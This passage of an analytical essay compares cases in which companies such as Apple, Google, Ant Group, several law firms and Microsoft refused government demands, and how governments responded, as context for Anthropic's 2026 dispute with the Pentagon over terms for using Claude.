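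This case also partly supports the Pentagon's fear of dependence. Israel, a foreign government, lost part of a military service because a company decided that Israel had broken the rules. The loss was manageable because another cloud was available, which is more a reason to have a second supplier than to blacklist the first.

### Ant Group after Jack Ma's speech

Ant Group, a Chinese company that runs the payment app Alipay, was about to sell shares in the fall of 2020. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, a record at the time. In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, its founder, Jack Ma, accused China's banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality and criticized the country's financial regulators. On November 2 the regulators summoned him and published draft rules for online lending. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

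The government then made Ant reorganize as a financial holding company under closer supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July. Alibaba, the online retailer he also founded, paid an antitrust fine of $2.8 billion in 2021.

The timing suggests that the government stopped the sale as punishment for the speech. Regulators had approved the sale only weeks before, and Ant's business hadn't changed in the meantime. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the speech had angered China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that he personally decided to stop the sale.

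But they also had a real problem to deal with. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, roughly $250 billion, and kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books. If many borrowers had stopped paying, banks would have taken nearly all the losses while Ant kept its fees. The draft rules required online lenders to fund at least 30% of loans they made jointly with banks. China also penalized other technology companies over the next two years, including the delivery company Meituan and the taxi app Didi, whose founders had made no such speech.

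Both explanations are probably partly right. Regulators may have wanted to restrain Ant for years, and the speech may have removed whatever political protection the company had. Under the American test from *Mt. Healthy*, the government would have to show that it would have stopped the sale even without the speech. No Chinese court examined that question, and Ant publicly promised to comply.

Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months. Over the next year, the founders of ByteDance and Pinduoduo, two other large internet companies, gave up their top posts, and Alibaba and Tencent each pledged billions of dollars to Xi's social goals. Those decisions may have had several causes, but no prominent Chinese executive seems to have made a comparable speech since. Ma was back in favor by February 2025, when he sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi and business leaders.

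### AI developers that have refused other governments

No public case outside the United States seems to match Anthropic's. AI developers have refused other governments, but those governments were acting as regulators, not customers.

In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The refusal led to the order, but the case is weak evidence of retaliation because enforcing such demands is a privacy regulator's job.

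Six months later, Meta declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission responded mildly, saying that companies that didn't sign would have to show in some other way that they followed the law, and could expect closer scrutiny. Most other leading developers signed, so Meta's refusal doesn't seem to have encouraged many others to refuse.

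In China, developers have to register most public chatbots with the government before release. A developer that refused to follow the official content rules would probably never launch its chatbot, and outsiders might never hear about the refusal. So the lack of known refusals in China is poor evidence that developers and the government agree.

### Why the outcomes differed

How easily a government could replace a company explains some of the cases well. The Pentagon could do without Google in 2018, Israel could move its data, and the Justice Department dropped its case against Apple as soon as someone else could open the phone. Anthropic was harder to replace and got much harsher treatment. The pattern doesn't hold for the law firms or Ant, because in those cases the government was trying to quiet critics, not buy a service.

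Penalties ended much sooner where companies could challenge them in independent courts. Courts struck down the orders against four law firms within about three months, while Ant's owners never had a realistic chance to overturn the suspension. Courts had less influence on peer companies, which had to decide what to do before the cases were over.

Publicity had mixed effects. Apple's open letter to customers won it allies and gave the government a reason to be careful, while Ma's speech probably made the punishment come sooner. Governments also use publicity. Clement told the appeals court that Trump's orders were "shouted from the rooftops" so that firms he hadn't targeted would make deals, which fits the earlier argument that punishment is worthwhile only if other suppliers see it. Qwest's case got no publicity at the time, and 25 years later nobody outside the government can say for certain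 whether the agency punished it.

A company's exposure to government retaliation depends on its customers' government revenue as well as its own. Google had little to lose by refusing, since it risked a $9 million contract when its parent company earned over $130 billion a year. The law firms also earned little from the government, but Paul Weiss still expected to collapse because its clients needed the government. Anthropic was in much the same position in March 2026, with few government sales and many customers who had government contracts.

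### How much seven cases can show

There are seven cases, counting the law firms as one and including Anthropic. Even if each of the four factors is rated only high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, so seven cases are too few to separate their effects. Trump was also president in three of the four American cases since 2016, which makes it hard to tell his habits from those of governments in general.

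Famous cases are a biased sample. Companies rarely make the news when they refuse a request without consequence or quietly give in. Even if governments accepted nine refusals out of ten, a list of well-known disputes would make punishment look common. Secret retaliation has the opposite effect, making punishment look rarer than it is. To estimate how often governments punish refusals, researchers would need a list of refusals selected without regard to their outcomes.

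The Google and Microsoft cases do support the more limited claim that a military can lose a supplier over ethical objections and respond without any formal penalty. The Pentagon had itself responded this way in its recent history, so its harsh treatment of Anthropic was a choice.

| Company | What the government wanted | Government's response | Replacement | Later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
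| Qwest, 2001 | Secret help with surveillance, according to Nacchio | Allegedly withheld a contract | A group led by Computer Sciences Corporation | Qwest reportedly refused again; other phone companies were reported to have cooperated |
| Apple, 2016 | Software to help unlock a phone | Court order, which it later dropped | An outside firm | Apple kept its position, and rivals supported it in court |
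| Google, 2018 | Continued work on drone video | Criticism, but no formal penalty | Palantir and others | Google returned to military work; Amazon and Microsoft had never left |
| Ant Group, 2020 | Acceptance of stricter financial rules | Stopped the share sale, forced a reorganization and imposed a fine | None needed | Ant complied, and other founders stepped back |
| Law firms, 2025 | No request at first; later, free legal work and policy changes | Executive orders that cut off access and threatened clients' contracts | None needed | Four sued and won in trial courts; nine settled; large firms challenged the government less often |
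| Microsoft, 2025 | Continued cloud service for a surveillance unit | No known formal penalty | Reportedly Amazon | Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Claude for "all lawful uses" | Government-wide ban and supply chain risk designations | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | Anthropic sued and kept its two limits; rivals accepted versions of the term |
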